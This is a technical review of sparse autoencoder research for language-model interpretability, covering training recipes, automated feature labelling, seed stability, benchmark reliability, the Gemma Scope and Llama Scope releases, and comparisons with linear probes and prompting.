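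Matching Pursuit gave the best reconstructions but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, its reconstructions got even better and its features got worse. This agrees with Conjecture's finding that an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong features. The ranking of designs may differ in real models, since the researchers had to guess how many features a language model has and how those features depend on each other. They recommend checking promising designs on real models afterwards.

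Other researchers have used the test to examine benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data and added null controls with random weights and a perfect SAE built from the true features. A benchmark that gives all of these similar scores is of little use for comparing real SAEs.

### What standardisation costs

A shared library also spreads its authors' choices. The main training example in the SAELens documentation uses a sparsity penalty of 5 and a learning rate of 0.00005. It raises the penalty gradually over the first 5% of training and lowers the learning rate over the last 20%. All four settings match those Anthropic published in April 2024. Anthropic had warned that it had not tested every choice separately and had aimed only to lower the training loss, which is not what researchers ultimately care about.

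Decode Research also warns that the defaults may not be optimal for real models, and suggests copying the settings of an existing SAE. This is sensible advice for a beginner, but many SAEs can end up sharing the same untested choices. If they produce similar features, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separately designed SAEs. AI agents may add to the problem, because Orchestra Research introduces the library as the primary one for SAEs in *SAELens*, a set of instructions for such agents.

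Different methods can also share a name. The SAELens version of Matching Pursuit adds a constant and an optional limit on the number of steps that are not in the original paper. Decode Research lists these differences, but someone who reads only that a study used Matching Pursuit would not know which version it was.

Shared code can spread errors too. Decode Research's *Releases* (2025) records two fixes from one day that October. One made the evaluation function behave the same by default in Python and on the command line. The other corrected tutorial code that read a setting from the wrong place. That setting controls whether each text begins with a special marker. Everyone who updates the library gets such fixes, which is an advantage over dozens of private codebases, but the fixes do not change results already published with an older version.

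Researchers who write their own code can find problems they would miss if they shared code. Marks's evaluation exposed the 128-token limit because it used longer texts than Bloom's. If Marks had run Bloom's evaluation at its default length, he would have got the same numbers and seen no discrepancy.

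## EleutherAI and the OpenAI recipe: open code made it possible to check the features themselves

In June 2024 OpenAI published a recipe for training very large SAEs and applied it to GPT-4. EleutherAI wrote open code that applies the recipe to open-weight models and added a cheap way to label features automatically. Researchers could then train the same SAE twice, apply SAEs to untrained networks, and compare trained SAEs with partly random ones. The recipe works on other models, but these experiments showed that SAEs can score well on the standard measures even when much of what they contain is random.

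### Keeping only the k largest features

The L1 sparsity penalty in the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues also makes useful features weaker than they should be. In the two-neuron example, it made a strength of 4.95 score better than the correct 5. Researchers can't tell beforehand how many features a given penalty will leave active.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty and kept a fixed number of features for each token:

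f = TopK(W_e (x − b_d))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The decoder is unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the encoder produces 5, 3, 0.4 and −1, the feature activations are 5, 3, 0 and 0, and the loss has no penalty that shrinks the 5. To check this, the team took trained SAEs, fixed which features were active, and searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. These were usually higher than the learned values in L1 SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs. Correcting the values closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two designs, so TopK must have other advantages. The team acknowledged one drawback, which is that TopK gives a comma as many active features as a technical term.

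The recipe also reduced the share of dead features, which reached 90% without countermeasures. It initializes each feature to detect the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. During training, an extra loss term trains the dead features to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. In OpenAI's largest SAE, which had 16 million features, only 7% were dead. Anthropic had trained an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet in which only 12 million of the 34 million features were alive.

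Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error fell predictably as they used more computing power or added features, and that TopK's lead over L1 grew with the number of features. Larger language models needed more features to reach the same error. The 16-million-feature SAE, trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

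OpenAI released its code, SAEs for GPT-2 Small, and a website for browsing features from GPT-2 and GPT-4, but not the GPT-4 SAEs. The accompanying announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), admits that many features were still hard to interpret and that OpenAI had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

### EleutherAI's version

EleutherAI's library, now called sparsify, re-implements OpenAI's recipe and tests whether it transfers. According to EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the library roughly follows that recipe and has no L1 option, because EleutherAI considers TopK an improvement with no real drawback. The library computes a language model's activations as it needs them instead of storing them on disk. This makes it practical to train SAEs on very large models, but users have to run the language model again for every setting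 they try.

EleutherAI also released trained SAEs for Llama 3 8B, an open model much larger than GPT-2 Small. These SAEs confirm that the basic recipe works beyond OpenAI's models. Outsiders have not been able to test the scaling results for GPT-4 because they have neither its activations nor its SAEs.

### Labelling a million features

Nobody can read through millions of features by hand. The automated method that Cunningham and colleagues had used asks a model to predict a feature's strength on every token, which is expensive. In July 2024 EleutherAI released code for a cheaper method. It estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. In the fuller version that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe, the procedure is as follows:

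1. Run the language model and the SAE on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Show Llama 3.1 70B 40 short excerpts that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and have it write a label. If the marked phrases are "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", a good label would be "idioms".
3. Give the label to a scoring model and test whether it can use the label to predict where the feature is active in other excerpts.

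The two main tests are detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scoring model has to pick out the excerpts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it gets excerpts with some tokens marked and has to determine whether the right tokens are marked. A label that names the right tokens but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

Both tests can be too lenient. Gao and colleagues cite a feature, found by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023, that responded to "stop" in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but random excerpts that don't activate the feature rarely contain "stop", so the tests rarely expose the error. EleutherAI had a model write new sentences from the labels, and for a significant share of the labels, none of the sentences activated the feature.

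Some features have no simple pattern in what activates them but clearly affect what the model writes. One in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation. To test the labels of such features, Paulo and colleagues also steered the model with each feature and checked whether its label fit the resulting text.

### The same SAE from two random starts

An SAE's training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If SAEs uncover a fixed set of features that the model uses, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025) at EleutherAI tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the seed.

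Two SAEs can contain the same features in a different order, so the researchers first had to match the features. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with its closest match, B1, would leave A2 with B2, at a similarity of only 0.1. The algorithm therefore pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1.

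Paulo and Belrose paired the features twice, once using the directions that determine when features activate and once using the directions that features add to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Most features fell clearly above or below the threshold, so the result doesn't depend much on its exact value.

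In SAEs with 32,768 features for a layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared, compared with only 30% in SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer, and about 35% of the features in a given SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Features without a match were harder to interpret on average, but some were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

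Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it. L1 SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even with the same number of active features. Earlier researchers had found that small L1 SAEs for GPT-2 shared over 90% of their features. OpenAI's TopK design reconstructs activations better, but its features are less repeatable. Agreement between seeds would not prove that features are real, since Nanda's rare features had the same detecting direction in both of his runs and meant nothing.

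Other researchers have adopted the matching rule, including in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026). *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) adds a check on whether ablating two matched features has the same effect on the output. This is useful because two features that point in similar directions may still do different things. In the image model DINOv2, more pairs passed this check in layer 11 than in layer 6.

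TopK features can also be unstable within a single SAE. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether features active on a text stayed active when the text was paraphrased. In GPT-2, rare features stayed active 64.5% of the time with k at 32 but 49.7% with k at 128, even though the larger k improved reconstruction. Many rare features only just make it into the top k, so a small change in wording can push them out. Some may respond to the wording itself, and those should switch off when it changes. Changing the training objective raised the rate at which rare features stayed active by about nine percentage points.

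### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used both of EleutherAI's libraries for a null control. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on four altered versions:

- **Before training:** the snapshot EleutherAI had saved before the model saw any text.
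- **Fully randomised:** every weight matrix replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance.
- **Partly randomised:** the same, except that the model kept its trained token vectors and output matrix.
- **Noise input:** the trained model, but with new random numbers in place of a token's vector each time the token appeared.

In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the randomised versions overlapped with those for the trained one. Only the noise-input version scored near chance. The trained version did better in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

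The likely explanation is that text has a lot of structure before a network processes it. A random network still gives the token "Tuesday" the same starting vector every time, and later layers carry some trace of it. An SAE can find that trace, and a labelling model will correctly label it "the word Tuesday". The noise-input version removes this regularity. Heap and colleagues also showed with toy data that random layers can preserve sparse structure and perhaps strengthen it, but did not establish which effect matters more in transformers.

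One simple measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. Most features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

The paper's original title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title identifies the measures as the problem, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still find things in trained models that random ones lack.

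### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Before that, they tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. Each SAE also had 3,200 features, with the correct number active at a time.

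When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, yet explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

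This is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, as Conjecture had found on a smaller scale, but weaker evidence about which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the artificial test in SAELens, where TopK again came first and Matryoshka last. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first on that test, using different training settings and a different score.

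For real activations, the team built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions that features add to the reconstruction are random and never change. Training can adjust only when each feature activates and how strongly.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** these directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when features activate are random and never change. Training can adjust only the activation thresholds and what each feature adds to the reconstruction.

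The team compared them with fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. To measure interpretability, the team had GPT-4o-mini label 200 features per SAE and then use the labels to predict which texts would activate those features. Sparse probing measures how well a single feature can identify a concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing replaces some feature activations at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if it changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

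The best baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. For BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features, the other results were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

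Korznikov and colleagues highlight baseline scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE on both, but the two scores come from different baselines. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across all the models and layers with repeated runs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

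The soft-frozen decoder can also partly learn useful directions. A vector can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the team raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which limits similarity with such a direction to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. Partial learning therefore can't explain all of the baseline's success.

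The interpretability result should be read more cautiously. A label describes when a feature activates, which depends on the encoder, and both decoder baselines have fully trained encoders. Their features may therefore be interpretable because the encoders learned something real. The frozen encoder is the better control, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

The probing result casts the most doubt on the measure used. Each SAE had 73,728 features, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many, some will match almost any concept by chance. They describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the same three baselines and report how far the new SAE beats them on each measure.

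### Auditing the benchmarks

Many of these measures come from SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs. In May 2026 David Chanin examined six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He ran each measure five times on the same SAE to see how much the score varied by chance. The last column shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before a single run of each can reliably tell them apart:

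| Measure | What it tests | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether one feature identifies a concept, on 5 datasets | 0.035 |
| sae-probes | The same, on 113 datasets | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a label predicts when a feature activates | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | Causal editing, as in the Paris example | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating 10 features removes a bias from a classifier | 0.031 |
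| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating 50 features harms one classifier but not others | 0.083 |

The TPP score averaged only 0.094, so a single run is almost uninformative. Judged against the same noise measurements, the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in sparse probing could easily be noise, but the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 in interpretability is probably real. This is only a rough guide, since Chanin measured the noise on a different SAE.

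Chanin also found that, with 500 features ablated, both SCR and TPP scores got worse as SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. On the artificial data from SynthSAEBench, SCR scores could fall as the SAEs' true quality rose. Chanin advises against using either measure.

The remaining measures can distinguish very different designs but are less reliable for small variations. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and on several measures a different variant scored best with each seed. The most reliable measure was sae-probes, partly because it uses many datasets, but even it did not separate these variants well. Many published improvements to SAEs are about this small, so some may be due to chance.

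### Useful features without a definitive list

Paulo and Belrose propose treating an SAE's dictionary as one of several possible ways to divide up a model's activity that may be useful in practice. Postal and school districts similarly divide the same city in different ways for different purposes. The evidence does not support the claim that an SAE recovers the one true set of features a model uses, but features that appear with only one seed can still have accurate labels and predictable effects.

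This defence works better for some uses than others. Someone who wants to detect toxic text needs only a few features that do so reliably, and can test them directly against simpler methods such as linear probes. But some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. A dictionary that leaves out different features each time someone trains it can't support that kind of guarantee.

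## Gemma Scope: a lab releases the trained dictionaries

Anyone can train an SAE with EleutherAI's code if they can pay for the computing. One SAE for one layer of a small model costs little, but researchers who want to follow a computation through a modern model need an SAE for every layer, which few universities could afford. At the end of July 2024, Google DeepMind released such a set, called Gemma Scope, for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Researchers used it to compare SAEs with much simpler methods, and the simpler methods usually did better.

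### Features in a closed model

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) described three SAEs for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code, to deception, or to dangerous content such as bioweapons. Anthropic cautioned against reading too much into these, since a feature for lying may reflect only the model's ability to recognize lies.

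To check the bridge feature, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations. Nearly all the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on references to other landmarks. Anthropic had picked this feature and three others partly because they were easy to interpret.

Readers could click through sample texts for each feature, but they couldn't try their own text or change a feature and see what the model did. Anthropic also withheld the model's size and left the units off some graphs, for safety and competitive reasons. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether a simpler method would have detected the same concepts or steered the model just as well.

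### More than 400 dictionaries

The main part of Gemma Scope covers every layer of two models, one with 2 billion parameters and 26 layers and one with 9 billion parameters and 42 layers. Each layer has separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, all in two dictionary sizes, for a total of 408 SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) also describes larger dictionaries of up to a million features for selected layers, and SAEs for three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Most SAEs come in several levels of sparsity, so the full release has over 2,000.

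Training the Gemma Scope SAEs took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Each SAE was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. Eight billion activation vectors from one position in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model fill about 100 tebibytes of disk, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes in all (a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes). Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing the vectors for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them, as users of EleutherAI's library have to.

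Google DeepMind released the SAEs under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and adapt them if they give credit. The Gemma models have a separate licence.

The team found that SAEs trained on the 9-billion-parameter base model worked almost as well on its chat version, so users could study chat behaviour without training new ones. Of the kinds of text the team tested, the SAEs did worst on multilingual European Parliament proceedings, probably because their training text was mostly English.

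### How JumpReLU works

Gemma Scope's SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU. Each feature has its own threshold θ, which training sets:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

Here z is the number the encoder computes for the feature. The penalty counts active features regardless of their strength, so it does not shrink their activations as the L1 penalty does. Unlike in a TopK SAE, the number of active features can vary from token to token.

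Suppose λ is 1 and only one feature covers a certain direction. If that feature has a strength of 5, leaving it out would add 25 to the squared error, while keeping it would add a penalty of 1, so the SAE should keep it. If its strength is 0.4, leaving it out would add only 0.16, so the SAE should leave it out. The best threshold here is 1, where the added error equals the penalty.

Thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in θ usually leaves the same features active, so training gets no signal about whether to raise or lower it. Lieberum and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of such a change from encoder values close to the threshold. They preferred JumpReLU because it reconstructed activations slightly better than the alternatives at the same sparsity. Human raters found its features about as interpretable as those of TopK and Gated SAEs.

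### An academic counterpart

In October 2024 a group at Fudan University and two other Shanghai research institutes released a similar set for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes 256 dictionaries, trained with 32,000 and 128,000 features at four positions in each of the model's 32 layers. A quarter are transcoders, which imitate the MLP instead of reconstructing its output.

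| | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Gao and colleagues | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Claude 3 Sonnet (closed) | GPT-4 (closed) | Gemma 2 (open) | Llama 3.1 8B (open) |
| Layers covered | The middle one | One late layer | All in two models, three in a third | All |
| Features per dictionary | 1 to 34 million | 128,000 to 16 million | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 or 128,000 |
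| Text used for training | Private | Private | Private | Public |
| Activation function | ReLU | TopK | JumpReLU | TopK, later converted to JumpReLU |

He and colleagues trained with TopK, then replaced it with a threshold chosen to keep the same average number of active features. TopK makes training easier to control because researchers can set the number of active features directly, and the threshold lets that number vary between tokens afterwards. Compared with standard SAEs, TopK cut active features from about 150 to 50 with no loss in reconstruction quality. This result, from a different model and newly written code, supports OpenAI's finding. The group left out OpenAI's extra loss term for dead features because dead features were rare.

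Llama Scope also shows that an academic group could produce a full suite. Its dictionaries are smaller than Gemma Scope's largest, but they were trained on public text that other researchers can use. Anyone who finds something in Gemma can now repeat the analysis on a model from another company.

### SAE probes against logistic regression

If SAE features correspond to concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should need less data and be less affected by misleading data than one that uses the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. Two of the five researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped create Gemma Scope.

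For each dataset, the team used SAEs to encode Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of every text. It then trained a logistic regression on the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

Reporting only the best test score from many SAEs makes SAEs look better than they are. To avoid this, the team imagined a user who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on separate validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the user's test results. With plenty of balanced data, the user would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and do slightly worse on average than without SAE probes. With small or unbalanced training sets, the user picked SAE probes more often, for up to 40 datasets, but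 gained no meaningful accuracy.

Validation data are a poor guide when labels are wrong or when the test texts differ from the training texts. For these cases the team compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average. One feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", illustrates why. It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a positive example above a negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64 because, despite its general label, the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

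The core results also held for Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope's dictionaries. The results conflict with an October 2024 Anthropic study that found a slight advantage for SAE classifiers. Anthropic used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and did the same with the raw activations for its baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works badly for raw activations. When they used the highest values for the SAE probes and only the last token for the baselines, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets. When they added a baseline that learns which tokens matter, the share fell to 8.7%.

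Anthropic's result may be correct for the single dataset it came from, which outsiders could not obtain, but it is not supported as a general claim. Kantamneni and colleagues published their results at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team describes them as "substantially more negative" than those in its earlier post.

### Steering against a plain request

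The Golden Gate Bridge feature had made SAEs famous for steering. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) at Stanford tested how well steering works for hundreds of concepts. They took 500 concepts at a time from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope features and tested two layers in each of the 2B and 9B chat models.

For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the team added 72 ordinary responses. One of the simplest methods, difference-in-means, averages the activations over each group and subtracts one average from the other. Researchers can add the resulting direction to the model's activations, just as they can with an SAE feature. Prompting is even simpler, since researchers just tell the model to include the concept.

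Another language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the user's request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. A fluent answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question gets 2, 0 and 2, so its overall score is 0. Detection scores are AUCs.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
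| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting beat the SAE feature in 94.5% of comparisons. Difference-in-means beat it in only 58.7%, but ReFT-r1, which also steers by adding a direction to the activations, beat it in 81.8%. Directions that detect a concept well are often poor at steering the model to produce it. The linear probe, for example, detected concepts very well but steered worse than the SAE.

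The detection result depends as much on the labels as on the features. When Wu and colleagues chose features by how well they fitted the training examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They accept that the lower score was partly due to the automatic labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract patterns. The detection task was also easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914.

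Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal and report that better labels also help with steering. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, the SAEs came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. This suggests that Gemma Scope contained useful steering directions that the original labels failed to identify. But LoRA itself scored well below prompting, and the supervised procedure needs examples of the desired concept, which removes one of the main attractions of SAEs.

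### Google DeepMind tests its own dictionaries

The Gemma Scope team ran its own test on a safety problem, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs did worse than a linear probe on this task too.

The training set contained harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful requests had a jailbreak added, meaning text designed to get around the model's safety training. The team also made harmful requests harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The test set drew on different collections of requests and used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. A probe that had learned only surface features of the training examples would fail on it.

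The linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the new kinds of prompt. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features could fit it, but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. The team had expected them to do better there than the linear probe, because a probe with few features should have less room to learn accidental patterns.

Google DeepMind suspected that the dictionaries were a poor match for the task, since even its SAEs for the chat model had not been trained on real conversations. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. On familiar kinds of prompt, probes using the original dictionaries scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the real activations, but on new kinds they scored 0.048 lower. The SAEs had therefore lost some of the information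 that helps a probe generalise.

The implications for SAEs in general are less clear. Harmful intent may not be one concept inside the model, or even a simple combination of a few. A linear probe would still work in that case, because it can combine thousands of weak signals. Smith and colleagues admitted that they were no longer sure even a perfect SAE should do best on this test.

The team said the result alone would not have changed its plans. It was persuaded because other groups had found similar failures in probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge, while clear successes were rare and often in contrived settings. The team set aside basic research on SAEs, suggested that the field had invested too much in them, and turned to other topics, including models trained to deceive. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring strange behaviour.

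### Finding errors in a dataset

Smith and colleagues had one success with SAEs, while preparing the experiment. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting questions instead of harm. The team fixed this before training the final probes. They doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, and pointed out that the fix helped the linear probe too.

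Kantamneni and colleagues give a more detailed example with CoLA, a standard collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Gemma Scope's largest dictionary for the 9B model has about a million features, and they found one that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. On its own, this feature predicted CoLA's labels with an AUC of 0.76. The researchers then read sentences that activated the feature but were labelled grammatical, and many looked ungrammatical to them.

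To check this, they had three language models label 1,000 random sentences, and the majority label differed from CoLA's in 25% of cases. When CoLA's creators had native speakers check the labels, the speakers disagreed with 13%. The researchers then trained a logistic regression and a 128-feature SAE probe on the original labels. On sentences where the majority disagreed with CoLA, the single feature matched the majority most often, followed by the SAE probe and then the logistic regression. This makes sense, because a classifier with many adjustable weights can learn the errors in its training labels more easily than a single feature, which has almost nothing to adjust. However, the three language models may label grammar similarly to Gemma, which would favour the feature.

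The logistic regression could also find the errors. Most of the sentences that it marked as ungrammatical but CoLA labeled grammatical were in fact ungrammatical. The SAE led the researchers to the problem first, but they could have found it without one.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the failures and successes follow a pattern. In the failed tests, researchers named a concept in advance and used the SAE to detect or produce it. SAEs work better, they argue, when researchers use them to discover concepts they haven't named in advance.

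SAEs can be expected to struggle with known concepts because their features leave out some of the information in the activations, while a classifier that uses the activations directly has access to all of it. But the classifier can find only a concept that somebody has already thought to label, whereas an SAE provides a list of candidates to search.

Peng and colleagues' main example is a study by Movva and others of what makes people click on news headlines. Movva's team trained an SAE on numerical representations of whole headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several others, including asking a language model directly, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.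 An unreliable feature matters less here than in a detector, because researchers can relabel the headlines and test the hypothesis without the SAE.

This defence explains most of the results, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. The errors in CoLA were an unknown problem, and logistic regression could reveal them. Kantamneni and colleagues also identified what a baseline classifier had learned by running it over millions of tokens and reading the texts it scored highest, but they did this after the SAE had shown them what was wrong. A fairer comparison would plant flaws in several datasets and give SAEs to some researchers and simpler tools to others, without telling either group what to look for.

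Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some people consider known concepts more important. A company that wants to block requests for help with weapons, for example, already knows what it is looking for, so on the current evidence it should use a linear probe, which is also cheaper.

### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a larger suite for its next family of models, Gemma 3. The lab had stopped basic research on SAEs, but *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team still hoped the tools would be useful to others. The suite covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. Every layer of all ten models has SAEs at three positions, as well as transcoders.

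Other dictionaries span several layers. For every model, a crosscoder describes four layers of the residual stream with one shared set of features. The two smallest model sizes also have cross-layer transcoders, which imitate all the MLP layers together and help researchers draw circuit graphs. Cross-layer transcoders are much harder to train because their number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, saved time by starting from the finished single-layer dictionaries and leaving out features that repeated one from an earlier layer.

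Several changes follow from what had gone wrong before. For the chat models, the team now trained further on real user prompts and the models' own answers. It added a penalty for features that are active very often, which tend to be hard to interpret, and this could eliminate those active on more than 10% of tokens. It also replaced the simple count of active features with a penalty for missing a target:

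penalty = λ · (2 / L*) · (L − L*)²

where L is the number of active features and L* is the target. With a target of 50, both 40 and 60 active features cost 4λ, and 50 cost nothing. For some settings, the team released copies trained from different random seeds, so users can check whether a feature appears in more than one.

Both releases came with a list of open problems. The 2024 list had a category for improving SAEs, but the new one does not. McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about new designs and more interested in debugging odd behaviour and tracing circuits. They still ask whether anyone can find practical tasks on which SAEs are competitive with simple baselines.

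### What researchers built on it in 2026

Many users in 2026 treated the dictionaries as standard tools. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page for the 4-billion-parameter chat model includes the few lines of SAELens code needed to load one. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to study how further training changes a model, a question on both of Google DeepMind's lists.

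Other researchers examined the dictionaries themselves. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested whether feature labels stay accurate across languages, scripts and rewordings, the weakness that the "living room" feature had exposed. It covered every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the main pattern also held in two smaller Gemma models and, broadly, in Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studied instability in the sets of features that SAEs produce. It compared all five sizes of Gemma 3 with GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models, using more dictionaries than most academic groups could have trained for one paper.

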